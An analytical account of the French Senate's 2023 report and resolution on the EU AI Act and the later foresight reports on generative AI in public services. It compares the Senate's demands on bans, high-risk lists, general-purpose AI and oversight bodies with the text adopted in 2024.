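# French Senate reports on the EU AI Act and generative AI, 2023–2025

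## How the French Senate takes positions on artificial intelligence

Between 2023 and 2025 the French Senate, the upper house of parliament, published two sets of reports on artificial intelligence (AI). The first concerns the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on AI. The Senate's European Affairs Committee adopted a report on the draft act on 30 March 2023, and on 9 May the committee's demands became the position of the whole Senate. The second set comes from the foresight delegation, a cross-party body of senators that studies long-term change. Starting in April 2024, it published a series on AI in French public services, including generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code in response to instructions).

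The Senate cannot amend a European law. The European Commission proposes such laws, and the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which is made up of ministers from the member states, negotiate and adopt them. A national parliament can tell its government what position to defend in the Council or write to the Commission directly, and the French Senate has a separate type of text for each.

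### Reports, resolutions and opinions

Senators first appoint a colleague as rapporteur to study a subject, hold hearings and propose a text or a report. This usually results in an information report (*rapport d'information*), which analyses the subject and makes recommendations but has no legal force. The European Affairs Committee and the foresight delegation both publish these reports.

A European resolution carries more weight, though it is not binding either. Article 88-4 of the French Constitution requires the government to submit draft EU laws to both chambers as soon as they reach the Council, and allows each chamber to adopt resolutions on them. In a guide for its members, the Sénat (2024) describes a resolution as a declaratory, non-binding commitment and advises against verbs that could read as an order to the government, such as *exige* ("demands"). This explains why the Senate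 "wishes", "recommends" and "invites" in the AI text, even when it strongly wants something.

A Senate resolution gives the government a list of objectives to pursue in the Council (Rapin, 2024, *Rapport d'information sur l'impact du Sénat sur l'élaboration des textes européens*). Jean-François Rapin chaired the European Affairs Committee throughout this period. The Senate's nearest thing to leverage is the scrutiny reserve, which rests on circulars from the prime minister. Each chamber has eight weeks to signal that it wants to take a position on a draft EU law. If it does, the government should avoid committing itself in the Council and, if necessary, propose postponing the vote. Afterwards, the government's secretariat for European affairs sends the Senate a note on how far negotiators took the resolution into account.

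The committee sends a political opinion (*avis politique*) directly to the European Commission, without going through the government. The Commission is supposed to reply within three months, but in the 2022–2023 session it did so in 28.5% of cases, a rate that Rapin calls unsatisfactory.

The committee uses resolutions and political opinions sparingly. Between October 2022 and September 2023, it handled 1,077 European texts and looked closely at 283 of them. The Senate adopted 18 resolutions in that time, and the committee sent 16 political opinions. The AI Act was one of the few files to get both.

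### From the committee room to resolution no. 100

The committee took up the AI Act on 30 March 2023, one day after an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in developing systems more powerful than OpenAI's latest. Rapin opened the meeting by asking whether Europe should pause or regulate faster. André Gattolin, one of the four rapporteurs, distrusted the motives behind the letter and argued that Google wanted time to respond to Microsoft, which had put ChatGPT into its search engine. His argument was odd given the signatories Rapin had mentioned, who were the head of Tesla and Twitter, a co-founder of Apple and more than a thousand academics and specialists. Catherine Morin-Desailly, another rapporteur, preferred to treat the letter as a warning. André Reichardt opposed any moratorium, arguing that private companies would ignore it and China would not wait.

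The committee had two documents before it. *Rapport d'information relatif à la proposition de législation européenne sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Gattolin, Morin-Desailly and colleagues, 2023), report no. 483, sets out the analysis. *Proposition de résolution européenne relative à la proposition de règlement* (Gattolin, Morin-Desailly and colleagues, 2023), draft resolution no. 484, contains the demands.

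Only one senator, Jacques Fernique, asked for changes to the draft. He wanted to delete two paragraphs on police and migration authorities, and he objected to a recital on the fundamental rights "of Europeans", which he thought set a double standard. Morin-Desailly agreed to change the recital to cover everyone's rights. She kept the first of the two paragraphs and rewrote the second, which had exempted police and border services from a rule that two people must check a biometric match. The new wording calls for a single human check. The committee then adopted the text, unanimously according to the letter that the Sénat (2023) sent to Brussels with the political opinion.

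Rapin sent the political opinion, which repeats the terms of the draft resolution, to the presidents of the Commission and the European Parliament on 3 April. The draft resolution went to the Senate's law committee, because Senate rules require a text from the European Affairs Committee to go through the permanent committee responsible for the subject. That committee can amend or reject the text. If it files no report within a month, and neither the government nor an opposition or minority group asks for a debate in the chamber, the text counts as adopted. The president of the Senate, a group leader, certain committee chairs or the government then have three clear days to request a debate. If none does, the text becomes a resolution of the Senate.

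A European resolution can become the position of the whole Senate without a vote in the chamber, as happened with the *Résolution européenne relative à la proposition de règlement du Parlement européen* (2023), no. 100 of 9 May. It carries the standard statement that the law committee's text had become the Senate's, and it cites draft no. 484 but no report from that committee. The missing report and the forty days between the draft and the resolution are consistent with tacit adoption, but they do not prove that the law committee let the deadline pass. This was the procedure in 2023; a 2025 proposal to amend the Senate's rules aimed to overhaul how it examines European resolutions.

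### The four rapporteurs

Four senators from the centre and the right wrote the Sénat's *Pour un déploiement de l'intelligence artificielle conforme aux valeurs européennes* (2023), according to its official summary. Gattolin, a senator for Hauts-de-Seine, belonged to the Rassemblement des démocrates, progressistes et indépendants, the group of President Emmanuel Macron's party. Morin-Desailly, from Seine-Maritime, sat with the Union Centriste. Cyril Pellevat (Haute-Savoie) and Elsa Schalck (Bas-Rhin) sat with the conservative Les Républicains. In May 2024, Morin-Desailly and Pellevat were vice-presidents of the European Affairs Committee and Schalck was a member. Gattolin was no longer listed on the committee.

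Two of them, Gattolin and Pellevat, had already published a report on AI with Claude Kern and Pierre Ouzoulias in January 2019. *Intelligence artificielle : l'urgence d'une ambition européenne* responded to the AI strategy that the Commission had presented in 2018. A Senate resolution on AI investment in Europe followed on 8 March 2019. There was no AI regulation to examine yet, and the senators worried that Europe invested far too little in AI.

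That worry carried over into 2023, when Gattolin and colleagues cited a 2021 study by the Commission and the European Investment Bank that found the United States had two and a half times as many small and medium-sized AI companies as the EU. This helps explain why their report, though so concerned with fundamental rights, also returns so often to the burden on European companies.

Morin-Desailly had worked on another area of digital policy before AI. According to Senate proceedings, the committee examined a draft resolution on online child sexual abuse in February 2023 that she had written with Ludovic Haye and Reichardt. At the AI meeting, Reichardt called the two issues the same fight and complained that the Commission was building a *usine à gaz*, a needlessly complicated contraption. Morin-Desailly also regretted that texts on related subjects fitted together so poorly.

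### The foresight delegation

Unlike the committee, the foresight delegation (*délégation à la prospective*) had no draft law to examine, no ongoing negotiation and no specific addressees. The delegation, which had 36 members and was chaired by Christine Lavarde in April 2024, chose a public service for each report in a series and asked how its staff used AI, how they could use it and what might go wrong. The first report, *IA, impôts, prestations sociales et lutte contre la fraude* (Rambaud and Vermeillet, 2024), covered tax offices, customs and social security funds.

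In a foreword to that first volume, Lavarde wrote that generative AI had immense potential for the state and local authorities, but that experiments so far were few and official announcements cautious. She argued that staff, users and citizens would accept the technology only if they trusted it, and that trust had to start with knowledge. This was why the work went sector by sector, an approach she hoped would dispel some of the fantasies about AI.

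The committee worked mainly on the conditions for putting AI systems on the European market. The delegation started from the complaint that French administrations barely used these systems, and its recommendations concern French ministries and agencies. Lavarde, of the delegation, also belonged to the European Affairs Committee, both in March 2023 and a year later.

### The Commission's proposal of April 2021

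The Commission published its proposal, COM(2021) 206, on 21 April 2021. The EU then had no general rules on AI, although the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applied to any system that processed personal data. The Commission wanted a "horizontal" law, one that applies across sectors, and it sorted AI systems by the risk they pose. Gattolin and colleagues described the scheme over several pages.

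At the top stood a short list of banned practices:

- systems that influence behaviour subliminally;
- systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age or disability in a way likely to cause harm;
- social scoring by public authorities or on their behalf;
- real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces for law enforcement, for example live facial recognition by the police.

The last ban had wide exceptions. Police could use such systems to look for missing children, prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or pursue suspects in serious crimes. A judge or an independent authority would have to authorise the use, which would be limited in time and place, and national law would have to allow the practice.

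Most of the proposal dealt with high-risk systems, which companies could sell only if they met specific obligations. A system was high-risk if it was a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covered, such as a toy, a machine or a medical device. It was also high-risk if it belonged to one of the areas listed in Annex III, which included biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, policing, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The Commission could add to this list later by delegated act, secondary legislation that it adopts itself.

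The proposal classified AI systems by their purpose and the setting in which people used them, regardless of the underlying technique. It covered face recognition that identifies a passer-by from a database, but the rapporteurs noted that it did not target face recognition that unlocks its owner's phone, which only confirms who someone is. Classifying by purpose is difficult for general-purpose AI, the models behind tools such as ChatGPT, because it has no single purpose. Morin-Desailly told the committee that providers of these models had so far remained outside the scope of the regulation.

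Most duties fell on providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider would have to identify and reduce its risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, meet standards for training data, keep technical documentation and automatic logs, and tell users about the remaining risks. The system would then be assessed for compliance. Providers could do this themselves for many Annex III systems, but remote biometric identification always required an outside body. A system that passed would receive the CE mark, the conformity mark also used on toys and appliances, and the provider would enter it in a European database. Any substantial modification would require a new assessment. After the sale, the provider would have to monitor the system and report serious incidents.

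Transparency duties applied to the class below high-risk systems. People would have to be told when they were dealing with a machine or looking at a deepfake (an artificially generated or altered image, recording or video), and when a system was detecting their emotions or sorting them by biometric traits.

Each member state would name one or more national authorities to enforce the law, with the power to investigate a system, order corrections and take it off the market. Fines could reach €30 million or 6% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover for banned practices and for high-risk systems that broke the rules on data. A European Artificial Intelligence Board, chaired by the Commission, would help the national authorities apply the law consistently.

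### The Council's general approach

The member states had rewritten much of this before the rapporteurs reported. In late 2022 the Council settled its general approach, the common position from which it negotiates with the European Parliament. France had held the Council's rotating presidency in the first half of that year, and Gattolin and colleagues attribute several changes to French work.

Some of these changes made the rules easier to meet. The Commission had asked for training data to be complete and free of errors, which is impossible with sizeable data sets, so the French presidency added "to the extent possible". The Commission had also classed as high-risk any system that helps judges research facts and law, which could include ordinary legal search engines. Member states removed the reference to research, so that the clause covered only the software it was meant for, which applies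 the law to a case.

Other changes protected governments' powers. The Commission had exempted only systems for "exclusively" military purposes, so technology with both civilian and military uses remained covered. The Council removed the word "exclusively" and added exemptions for defence and national security. It also exempted police, migration and border authorities from the requirement that two people check each biometric match.

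In a few places the Council was stricter than the Commission or trusted it less. It extended the ban on social scoring to private companies. It deleted the annex of techniques that defined what counted as AI, which removed the Commission's power to revise that definition alone. It also put representatives of the member states in charge of the European Board and made the Commission an observer.

The rapporteurs endorsed most of these changes. Where they backed the Council's general approach, they were asking the French government to defend a position it had already accepted and partly drafted. Such demands are easy to satisfy, so they are poor evidence of the Senate's influence.

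Timing also limited that influence. The resolution came two years after the proposal and about half a year after ministers had agreed on their position, too late for the scrutiny reserve to delay the Council's first round. The Senate's remaining chance to influence the AI Act was the negotiation with the European Parliament, which had not yet voted on its own version in March 2023. Rapin concluded in 2024 that the Senate needed to make its opinions known earlier.

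## What the four rapporteurs asked for in 2023

The four rapporteurs wanted the AI Act to protect people better and burden European companies less. Their demands are in the French Senate's *Résolution européenne relative à la proposition de règlement* (2023), and most of their reasons are in the report by Gattolin and colleagues. They gave hardly any reasons for a few of the boldest demands.

Many of the demands were not new. Two EU bodies had published their view of the Commission's proposal in June 2021, in the *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 5/2021*. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together national data protection authorities, such as France's CNIL, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. The senators cite this opinion, which sometimes contains an argument that their own report lacks.

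### Who gave evidence

The report lists nineteen people who spoke or wrote to the rapporteurs. Ten of them worked for the French government, including four from the interior ministry and the economy ministry official in charge of negotiating the AI Act. The other nine were:

- a European Commission official;
- two researchers from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights;
- the chair of the Council of Europe's committee on AI;
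- the CNIL's director of technology;
- representatives of two NGOs, European Digital Rights and the consumer federation BEUC;
- a representative of France Digitale, an association of start-ups;
- one academic, the AI professor Laurence Devillers.

The list includes no AI developers, insurers, health-app makers or social networks, although the senators wanted stricter rules for the last three.

### General-purpose AI and the definition of AI

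The Senate asked for specific duties for providers of general-purpose AI because use of these systems was growing and they might pose risks. Morin-Desailly told the committee that the press was full of ChatGPT's feats, so the law had to cover systems that can do many different tasks, such as creating text and images from large amounts of existing data. Rapin put this demand first in his covering letter to Brussels. Yet the report's analysis contains no argument for it, and the Senate's official summary leaves it out, which suggests it was added late.

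The senators did not say what the duties should be. The member states had gone a little further in their general approach, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). Some of the requirements for high-risk systems would apply to general-purpose AI, and a later implementing act would specify how, after consultation and an impact assessment. Morin-Desailly was right that the Commission's proposal left out providers of general-purpose AI, but the French government had already accepted the Council's text, which covered them.

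The Senate also objected to how the Commission defined AI. The proposal covered software that used any technique listed in an annex (machine learning, logic-based and statistical methods) to produce content, predictions, recommendations or decisions. The Commission could revise the annex by delegated act. EU law allows delegated acts to change only the "non-essential elements" of a law, and the rapporteurs argued that the definition of AI, the law's subject, was essential.

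The rapporteurs preferred to write the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) definition of an AI system into the regulation. Under that definition, an AI system takes in data from machines or people, builds a model of its surroundings and uses the model to propose outcomes, with some degree of autonomy. The definition does not depend on a list of techniques, so it should become outdated more slowly. Its examples of outputs were predictions, recommendations and decisions. The Commission's definition also included "content", the word that best fits ChatGPT. The OECD's examples are only illustrations, so its definition would not have excluded generative AI, but the Commission's wording was clearer on this point.

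### A more exact high-risk list, and a longer one

The rapporteurs worried that a vague Annex III could lead companies the law did not target to take on its duties anyway, and could deter investors. The Commission had always maintained that not every system in a listed area was high-risk. But according to Gattolin and colleagues, it never clearly backed this reading, and the Parliament and the Council continued to interpret the annex differently.

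The rapporteurs' example was point 8(a), the justice entry from which the Council had already deleted the word "search". The Commission's wording covered tasks from searching for facts and law to applying the law to a case, although the Commission was targeting predictive justice, software that suggests how a court should decide. With "search" in the text, the French case-law search engines Doctrine and Lexbase could have faced the same duties as software that recommends a judgment, including risk management, automatic logs and a conformity assessment.

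This shows how much one word can matter in the annex, but the senators did not name any other phrase to cut. French negotiators could do little with a general request for precision.

The requests to lengthen the list were more concrete. The Senate wanted it to include systems that:

- may influence or harm the rights of vulnerable people, especially children;
- may directly affect people's health;
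- set insurance premiums;
- evaluate medical treatments or serve medical research;
- form part of health and wellness apps;
- decide where to send the police first.

The rapporteurs justified the last of these by saying that such software could cause serious discrimination and that the annex already covered the dispatch of emergency services. The entries on insurance, medical treatments and medical research closely follow examples of risky uses that the EDPB and EDPS had said were missing from the list, and the rapporteurs added no further argument for them. The Council had already added life and health insurance, but the Senate's wording would also cover car and home insurance.

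Several of these entries are much vaguer than the word "search". It is hard to say where "a direct impact on people's state of health" ends, and an AI component of a wellness app might only suggest a walk. The senators could have lengthened the list without making it vague, but they did not draft their additions with the care they asked of the Commission. As written, the additions would have increased the over-compliance the senators feared.

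The Senate also wanted the definition of high risk to include systemic risks, meaning risks to people collectively. The rapporteurs gave the example of opaque systems that lead people to censor themselves for fear of surveillance, even if nobody can prove a breach of an individual's rights. The EDPB and EDPS had also asked for an assessment of risks to groups and to society.

The senators therefore asked to add applications that may damage the environment, of which they gave no example, and recommendation algorithms that keep users on social media longer by promoting disinformation and divisive content. Morin-Desailly told the committee that the second category meant, in short, all social networks. The text is narrower, and a platform could argue that its algorithm promotes whatever users like to watch.

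The rapporteurs accepted that the Commission would need to update the list after the law passed. They wanted scientists and AI practitioners to examine each change first, so that lawyers would not write the rules alone. They also wanted a public register of the public bodies that use high-risk systems.

### Bans for companies as well as the state

The Senate wanted everything the act banned in the public sector to be banned in the private sector too. The rapporteurs reasoned that the threat to people's rights depends on what a system is for, not who runs it. They thought social scoring went against the EU's principle of solidarity whoever did it. The Council had already extended the ban on social scoring to companies. It had also added a ban on systems that exploit people's social or economic vulnerability, a ban the Senate wanted as well.

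The rapporteurs took the "slippery slope" argument seriously. They noted that Google had promised some years earlier not to use facial recognition and had since relaxed its position. They expected someone would always find a good reason for one more exception, citing the recent French debate about image-recognition software for the Paris Olympics.

The Senate therefore asked for further bans on emotion recognition, on systems that categorise people in public places (for targeted advertising, for example), and on systems that use biometric data to sort people by sensitive traits such as ethnic origin. The EDPB and EDPS had asked for similar bans on emotion recognition and biometric sorting.

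The report and the resolution differ on emotion recognition. Gattolin and colleagues would allow it for research and health, as would the EDPB and EDPS, who mentioned patients for whom it is important. The French Senate's resolution calls for a general ban without exceptions. Read literally, it asked the French government to defend a ban on medical tools that the rapporteurs wanted to allow. The rapporteurs also complain that the Commission had not classed emotion recognition as high-risk, yet they later include emotion detectors in their own list of high-risk police systems.

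The Senate wanted the ban on remote biometric identification to cover identification after the fact as well as in real time, because both can be equally intrusive. The rapporteurs thought later identification might even be worse, since it can be used to track people's past movements. The EDPB and EDPS had made a similar point about identifying people who had attended a political protest, and they wanted to ban automated recognition in public places in any context. The senators were not willing to go that far and kept exceptions for the police, but they asked for clearer criteria to keep these from growing in practice. They also wanted the same restrictions to apply in virtual public spaces, because of the development of the metaverse.

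### Defence, police and borders

The Senate supported the Council's exclusion of military, defence and national security systems from the act. The rapporteurs observed that technology with both civilian and military uses was increasingly common and that the act's transparency rules were poorly suited to it. Such a system would still have to pass the act's checks before any civilian use.

The senators wanted looser rules for the police but no general exemption. They argued that criminals could exploit full transparency to gain information or attack the systems. They therefore wanted the police to be very open with parliaments and supervisory authorities, but not always with the public. The report would exempt all police, border, immigration and asylum authorities from registering in the public EU database of high-risk systems. The resolution's exception to its own public register is narrower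 and applies only where openness would endanger law enforcement.

The rapporteurs considered the Commission's two-person check of biometric matches expensive and of little use, because Article 22 of the GDPR already prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing. This argument is weak because the GDPR does not govern police work on criminal cases, which falls under a separate directive. Requiring a human to decide also does not catch that person's mistakes, which is the purpose of a second check. Morin-Desailly added that the requirement would double the staff needed and that the interior ministry, which would have had to provide them, thought it ineffective.

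Besides objecting to the number of checks, Fernique told the committee that the Defender of Rights, who heads an independent French authority, had called for human rights impact studies throughout a system's life. He also argued that some migration technologies should be among the banned practices, naming remote biometric identification, drones and software that predicts migration flows, which he thought could conflict with the right to asylum. The rapporteurs did not take up these bans. Morin-Desailly replied that the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights saw benefits in AI for managing migration and asylum claims, and Gattolin added that it shortened processing times.

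Morin-Desailly kept the paragraph on looser rules for the police and defended it by saying that the EU's Court of Justice would watch over the safeguards. Fernique suggested the single human check in the final text, which was a small improvement on a draft that had only rejected the second check.

### Checks before sale

The Senate wanted assessment by third parties, rather than by providers, to become the general rule, and did not limit this to high-risk systems. The report gives no reason. The EDPB and EDPS, which had asked for third-party assessment of high-risk systems only, argued that nobody yet fully understood the risks of AI and that outside checks would increase legal certainty and confidence.

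The English version of the text that the committee sent to Brussels, the French Senate's *Political opinion on the Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament* (2023), is weaker because it only "expresses hope" that third-party assessment "will become widespread". The translation also turns the French text's support for two lists, one of banned practices and one of high-risk practices, into support for a list of banned practices "including" high-risk ones.

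In its passage on innovation, the Senate notes that assessment before sale fits badly with how companies develop products. Developers move back and forth between closed testing and the market, releasing prototypes along the way. The report attributes this to experts and AI company representatives, although France Digitale is the only business organisation on its list of witnesses. The report recommends clarifying the assessment obligation.

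The resolution calls for outside checks on all AI systems but also expresses doubt that checks before sale suit the industry. These positions would be compatible if an outside body assessed only finished products and the law exempted prototypes, but the resolution does not propose this and leaves negotiators to reconcile the two. Outside assessment would also cost small companies more than checking their own work, which is in tension with the aim of lighter burdens.

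Two other requests would have eased providers' obligations. The rapporteurs considered the duty to list all foreseeable misuses of a system impossible to meet as it stood, and the Senate wanted it better defined. The Senate also wanted providers to manage only the risks they had identified. That is reasonable as long as the duty to look for risks remains strict, because otherwise a company that looks less carefully would have fewer risks to manage.

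### Training data

The Senate wanted providers to verify, before using any data, that it had been obtained lawfully and in line with EU data protection rules. Gattolin told the committee that stolen data looks just like lawfully acquired data. He said, without naming the country, that French intelligence services regularly reported thefts of public and semi-public data by a major power that was developing machine learning.

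The duty would also cover non-personal data, but data protection law barely covers such data, and the senators did not specify what else "lawfully" should mean. They did not mention copyright in training data. They mentioned intellectual property only when discussing inspections, where the Senate wanted regulators to keep company data confidential but did not want companies to be able to refuse regulators access.

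The rapporteurs accepted the Council's softer standard for data quality but wanted better documentation in return. Providers would have to record where and when they collected their data and what gaps they had found. The Senate also supported letting providers process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, with safeguards against commercial misuse.

The rapporteurs wanted the AI Act to state that it leaves the GDPR intact, and they did not want a system that complies with one law to count automatically as complying with the other. They pointed out that the AI Act mostly binds providers, while the GDPR binds whoever controls the data processing. But they also asked data protection authorities for guidelines on how flexibly the GDPR could be interpreted, so that it would not hold back AI in Europe.

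### People on the receiving end

In the proposal, "users" meant the organisations that operate an AI system, not the people it affects, such as someone whose benefit claim it assesses. The Senate wanted providers and users to inform everyone exposed to a system about it in terms they could understand. It also suggested an alert mechanism through which people could report misuse, poor performance or breaches of the act, even if they had suffered no direct harm.

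The rapporteurs said in their report that affected people should be able to take their case to a court or an administrative authority, but the resolution did not include this. In committee, Senator Pierre Ouzoulias asked whom citizens could challenge over a decision: the algorithm, its designer or the person who used it. The Council of the EU had already backed letting anyone who suspected a breach complain to the market surveillance authority, so the resolution was weaker on remedies than the Council's position.

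### Sandboxes and investment

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a new system for a limited time while a regulator supervises. The rapporteurs doubted that the Commission's version offered much, since companies seemed to remain bound by all the usual rules and gained only easier access to advice. The Council had since allowed tests in real-world conditions. Gattolin wanted sandboxes to allow more exceptions to the rules. The resolution does not repeat this, but asks for sandboxes that work as similarly as possible in every country and give preferential access to small companies and start-ups.

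The report suggests that access could even be free for them. The rapporteurs preferred this to exempting small companies from the rules, because a small company's algorithm can do a lot of damage if it is widely used. This is one of the report's better arguments, and it shows that the rapporteurs did not always equate helping start-ups with reducing their duties.

The Senate also called for investment in a sovereign European AI industry and for a stronger European role in international standards bodies. The rapporteurs argued that if European requirements became international standards, the burden would also fall on companies that do not sell in Europe.

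### The CNIL and the European Board

The Senate recommended the CNIL as France's supervisor for the act, except where the act provided otherwise. The rapporteurs cited its experience with AI systems that use personal data, which made up most of the systems concerned, and said a single point of contact would be convenient for companies. They added that the CNIL would need more AI engineers and specialist lawyers. The EDPB and EDPS had recommended data protection authorities for this role in every member state, though they had an interest in the outcome, since the CNIL is a member of the EDPB. The committee left the recommendation of the CNIL out of the political opinion, presumably because the choice of a French regulator was a matter for France.

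The rapporteurs wanted a more independent European AI Board, to avoid both concentrating power in the Commission and scattering it too widely among the member states. The Board would include scientists and practitioners who could give technical advice quickly, partly to help countries with little expertise of their own. It would advise on later changes to the act, especially to Annex III, and issue opinions without waiting for the Commission to ask. The Council had already given the Board more autonomy and more tasks.

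### A pause, or rules that can keep up

The open letter calling for a pause led the committee to ask whether any law could keep up with AI. Gattolin blamed Google's commercial interests, and Rapin then asked him about the many academics who had signed. Gattolin replied that AI was a formidable competitor for academics and politicians too. Rapin concluded that some people wanted a moratorium to gain more or lose less. Neither discussed whether the risks described in the letter were real.

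Morin-Desailly was more open to a moratorium and accepted that working out good rules might require a pause. She mainly wanted rules that could adapt, because reopening a directive takes many years. Reichardt rejected a moratorium outright and feared that AI would soon spread into areas not foreseen in either the act or the resolution.

Gattolin answered that the European Board, with scientists among its members and the right to act on its own initiative, could reclassify risks. This overstated the Senate's request, because the Board could recommend a change to the high-risk list but only the Commission could make it.

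Another senator, Louis-Jean de Nicolaÿ, doubted that European rules could work in a globalised market and wanted to involve the United Nations. Gattolin saw the rules as a first step that would give Europe a basis for talks with the other OECD countries. Harder negotiations with China and Russia could come later.

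## What became of the Senate's requests

### The Commission's reply

The European Commission (2023) answered the committee's political opinion on 19 July 2023, about two weeks after the three-month deadline. The European Parliament had already endorsed its negotiating position on 14 June, according to European Sources Online, so the final wording was up to the Parliament and the Council. The Commission promised to act as an impartial mediator between them.

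The European Commission agreed that the OECD definition was a good basis for defining AI. But it defended the delegated acts that would have let it revise the list of AI techniques, arguing that the technology changes quickly and may bring unknown risks. It did not address the senators' objection that the definition was too essential to change by delegated act.

The Commission's clearest refusal was on data. The Senate regretted that the proposal did not specifically address mass surveillance by large private companies, and it wanted providers to verify that they had obtained their data lawfully. The Commission saw no need for further rules because data protection law already covers the collection of personal data. Both of the Senate's points also concerned non-personal data, which the Commission did not address in its answer.

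The Commission only took note of most of the proposed bans. It pointed out that the Council had already extended the ban on social scoring to companies and that data protection law already stopped companies from using some biometric systems. It also thought the directive on unfair commercial practices dealt with economic harm. That directive protects consumers from traders, so it would not help an employee whose employer used AI to exploit their debts.

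The Commission also only acknowledged the Senate's request for third-party assessment. It was more open on high-risk systems, and said it would examine the Senate's proposed additions to the list and might consider a register of the AI that public authorities use.

### The adopted text

Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023, and the Act became law the following year. The table compares the Senate's main demands with the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, as originally adopted.

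| The Senate's demand | The adopted Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Specific duties for providers of general-purpose AI | Articles 51–55: technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training content; further duties for the most capable models | Met |
| The OECD definition of AI, which the Commission could not revise alone | Article 3(1): wording close to the OECD's, with no annex of techniques | Met |
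| A ban on social scoring by companies as well as the state | Article 5(1)(c): applies to both | Met |
| A general ban on emotion recognition | Article 5(1)(f): a ban at work and in education only, with medical and safety exceptions | Partly met |
| A ban on remote biometric identification that also covers later identification | Articles 5(1)(h) and 26(10): a ban on live police use, with exceptions; conditions for later searches | Partly met |
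| Social media recommendation algorithms on the high-risk list | Annex III: not listed | Not met |
| Third-party assessment as the general rule | Article 43: most providers of Annex III systems assess their own | Not met |
| A public register of public bodies that use high-risk systems | Articles 49 and 71: public bodies register their use in an EU database, with a closed section for police and migration | Met |
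| A way for affected people to report problems, even without direct harm | Article 85: anyone can complain to the authority about a suspected breach | Met |
| Similar sandboxes everywhere, with preferential access for small companies | Articles 57, 58 and 62: common rules, priority access and generally no charge for small companies | Met |
| A more independent European Board that includes scientists | Articles 65–68: a Board of member states that can issue opinions unprompted, and a separate scientific panel | Partly met |

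The OECD revised its definition of AI in November 2023, adding "content" to the examples of what AI produces. This removed the one advantage of the Commission's original definition, and the Act uses the new wording. The Act's medical exception for emotion recognition matches the rapporteurs' report rather than the resolution.

Police who use identification after the fact to search for a suspect need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority within 48 hours at the latest, and may not use it for untargeted searches. This partly addresses the rapporteurs' concern about tracking people's past movements, but does not ban the practice. Article 14(5) also keeps the two-person check of biometric matches, although EU or national law can waive it for police, migration and border authorities if it would be disproportionate.

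The high-risk list includes software that decides where to send the police first, as the Senate had asked. It also covers life and health insurance, but not car and home insurance. The list omits wellness apps and environmental harm. The Act uses the term "systemic risk" for dangers from the most capable general-purpose models, not for the collective harms the senators had in mind.

Article 6(3) addresses the senators' fear of over-compliance. A system in a listed area is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task, but one that profiles people is always high-risk. This exemption helps companies more than removing single words from the annex would have, though they still have to judge whether it covers their systems.

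The adopted Act moved away from the Senate's position on defence by restoring the word "exclusively" to the military exemption, so a system sold for both military and civilian purposes has to comply.

### Who else wanted the same

The table marks six of the Senate's demands as met, but these matches do not show that the Senate influenced the Act. Five of the six were already in the Council's general approach, at least in outline, months before the rapporteurs reported. The sixth concerned the definition. The Council had already removed the annex of techniques, and the Parliament chose wording close to the OECD's in June 2023.

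The Senate did worse when it asked for more than the Council had, getting only part of what it wanted or nothing. These requests concerned emotion recognition, after-the-fact biometric identification, recommendation algorithms, third-party assessment and scientists on the Board.

Some of the Senate's partial successes more likely came from the European Parliament. It had voted to ban emotion recognition at work, in education, in policing and at borders, and the bans at work and in education survived the negotiations. It had also voted to classify the recommendation systems of very large social networks as high-risk, but negotiators dropped this. The European Parliament failed to secure that change even though it could have blocked the whole Act, so a non-binding resolution from one chamber of a national parliament had little chance.

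### How the Senate rated its own influence

In Senate report no. 606, published in May 2024, Rapin judged the outcome more favourably, concluding that the final compromise met most of the Senate's demands, but not the one for third-party assessment. The AI resolution is therefore among the 11 of 18 resolutions (more than 61%) that he considered wholly or mostly taken into account. Five others had a partial effect, and negotiators did not follow the remaining two.

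The 61% figure counts resolutions, not individual requests, so it does not measure how much of what the Senate asked for it obtained. A resolution with dozens of demands, like the one on AI, counts as much as one with only a few.

Rapin based his ratings on information from the government's secretariat for European affairs. He sorted the resolutions into three categories (full or nearly full success, partial success, and no effect) and admitted that this was somewhat schematic. The secretariat wrote no follow-up note on three resolutions because they concerned diplomacy or the Commission's whole work programme, but Rapin still counted two of them among the 11 successes.

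This method can show that the outcome resembles what the Senate wanted, but not that it would have been different without the Senate. Rapin noted that resolutions are more successful when the government promotes or supports them in the Council, which makes it even harder to separate the Senate's influence from the government's.

His summary of the AI resolution also leaves out the proposed bans and general-purpose AI, though it covers the OECD definition, the longer high-risk list, the alert mechanism and the role of the CNIL. Leaving out the bans makes the result look better, because the Senate got only part of what it wanted on emotion recognition and biometric identification. Rapin also wondered whether adding a scientific panel and an AI Office to the European Board was too much administration, although the Senate had asked for scientists to advise on the Act.

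### The French government and foundation models

The resolution asked the French government to defend specific duties for providers of general-purpose AI, but in late 2023 the government argued for a different approach. Rapin reports that veiled opposition from France, Germany and Italy, which wanted more flexible rules to protect the growth of European AI companies, made the final deal hard to reach.

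The dispute was about foundation models, the large general-purpose models used to build other products. In a joint paper in November 2023, the three governments proposed that the Act regulate uses of AI rather than the models. Model developers would follow codes of conduct and publish information about their models, but at first they would face no penalties for breaking the codes.

The Senate's resolution had clearly asked for duties under the regulation itself, and a code of conduct without penalties is much weaker than that. In the government's defence, the Senate had not said what the duties should be, and it also wanted to avoid burdening European companies.

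The Senate got the binding duties it wanted for general-purpose AI, even though the French government, which was supposed to argue for them, opposed them. This makes the result particularly hard to credit to the Senate.

The National Assembly's European affairs committee was closer to the government. On 15 November 2023 it adopted a political opinion by Constance Le Grip, a member of President Macron's party. Le Grip (2023) wrote in *Avis politique sur le règlement établissant des règles harmonisées concernant l'intelligence artificielle* that Europe should embrace AI "without unreasonable fear". She wanted compliance criteria to take company size into account, sandboxes to be quick and simple to set up, and the Act to include a date for its own revision. The opinion did not ask for new bans or for specific duties for general-purpose AI.

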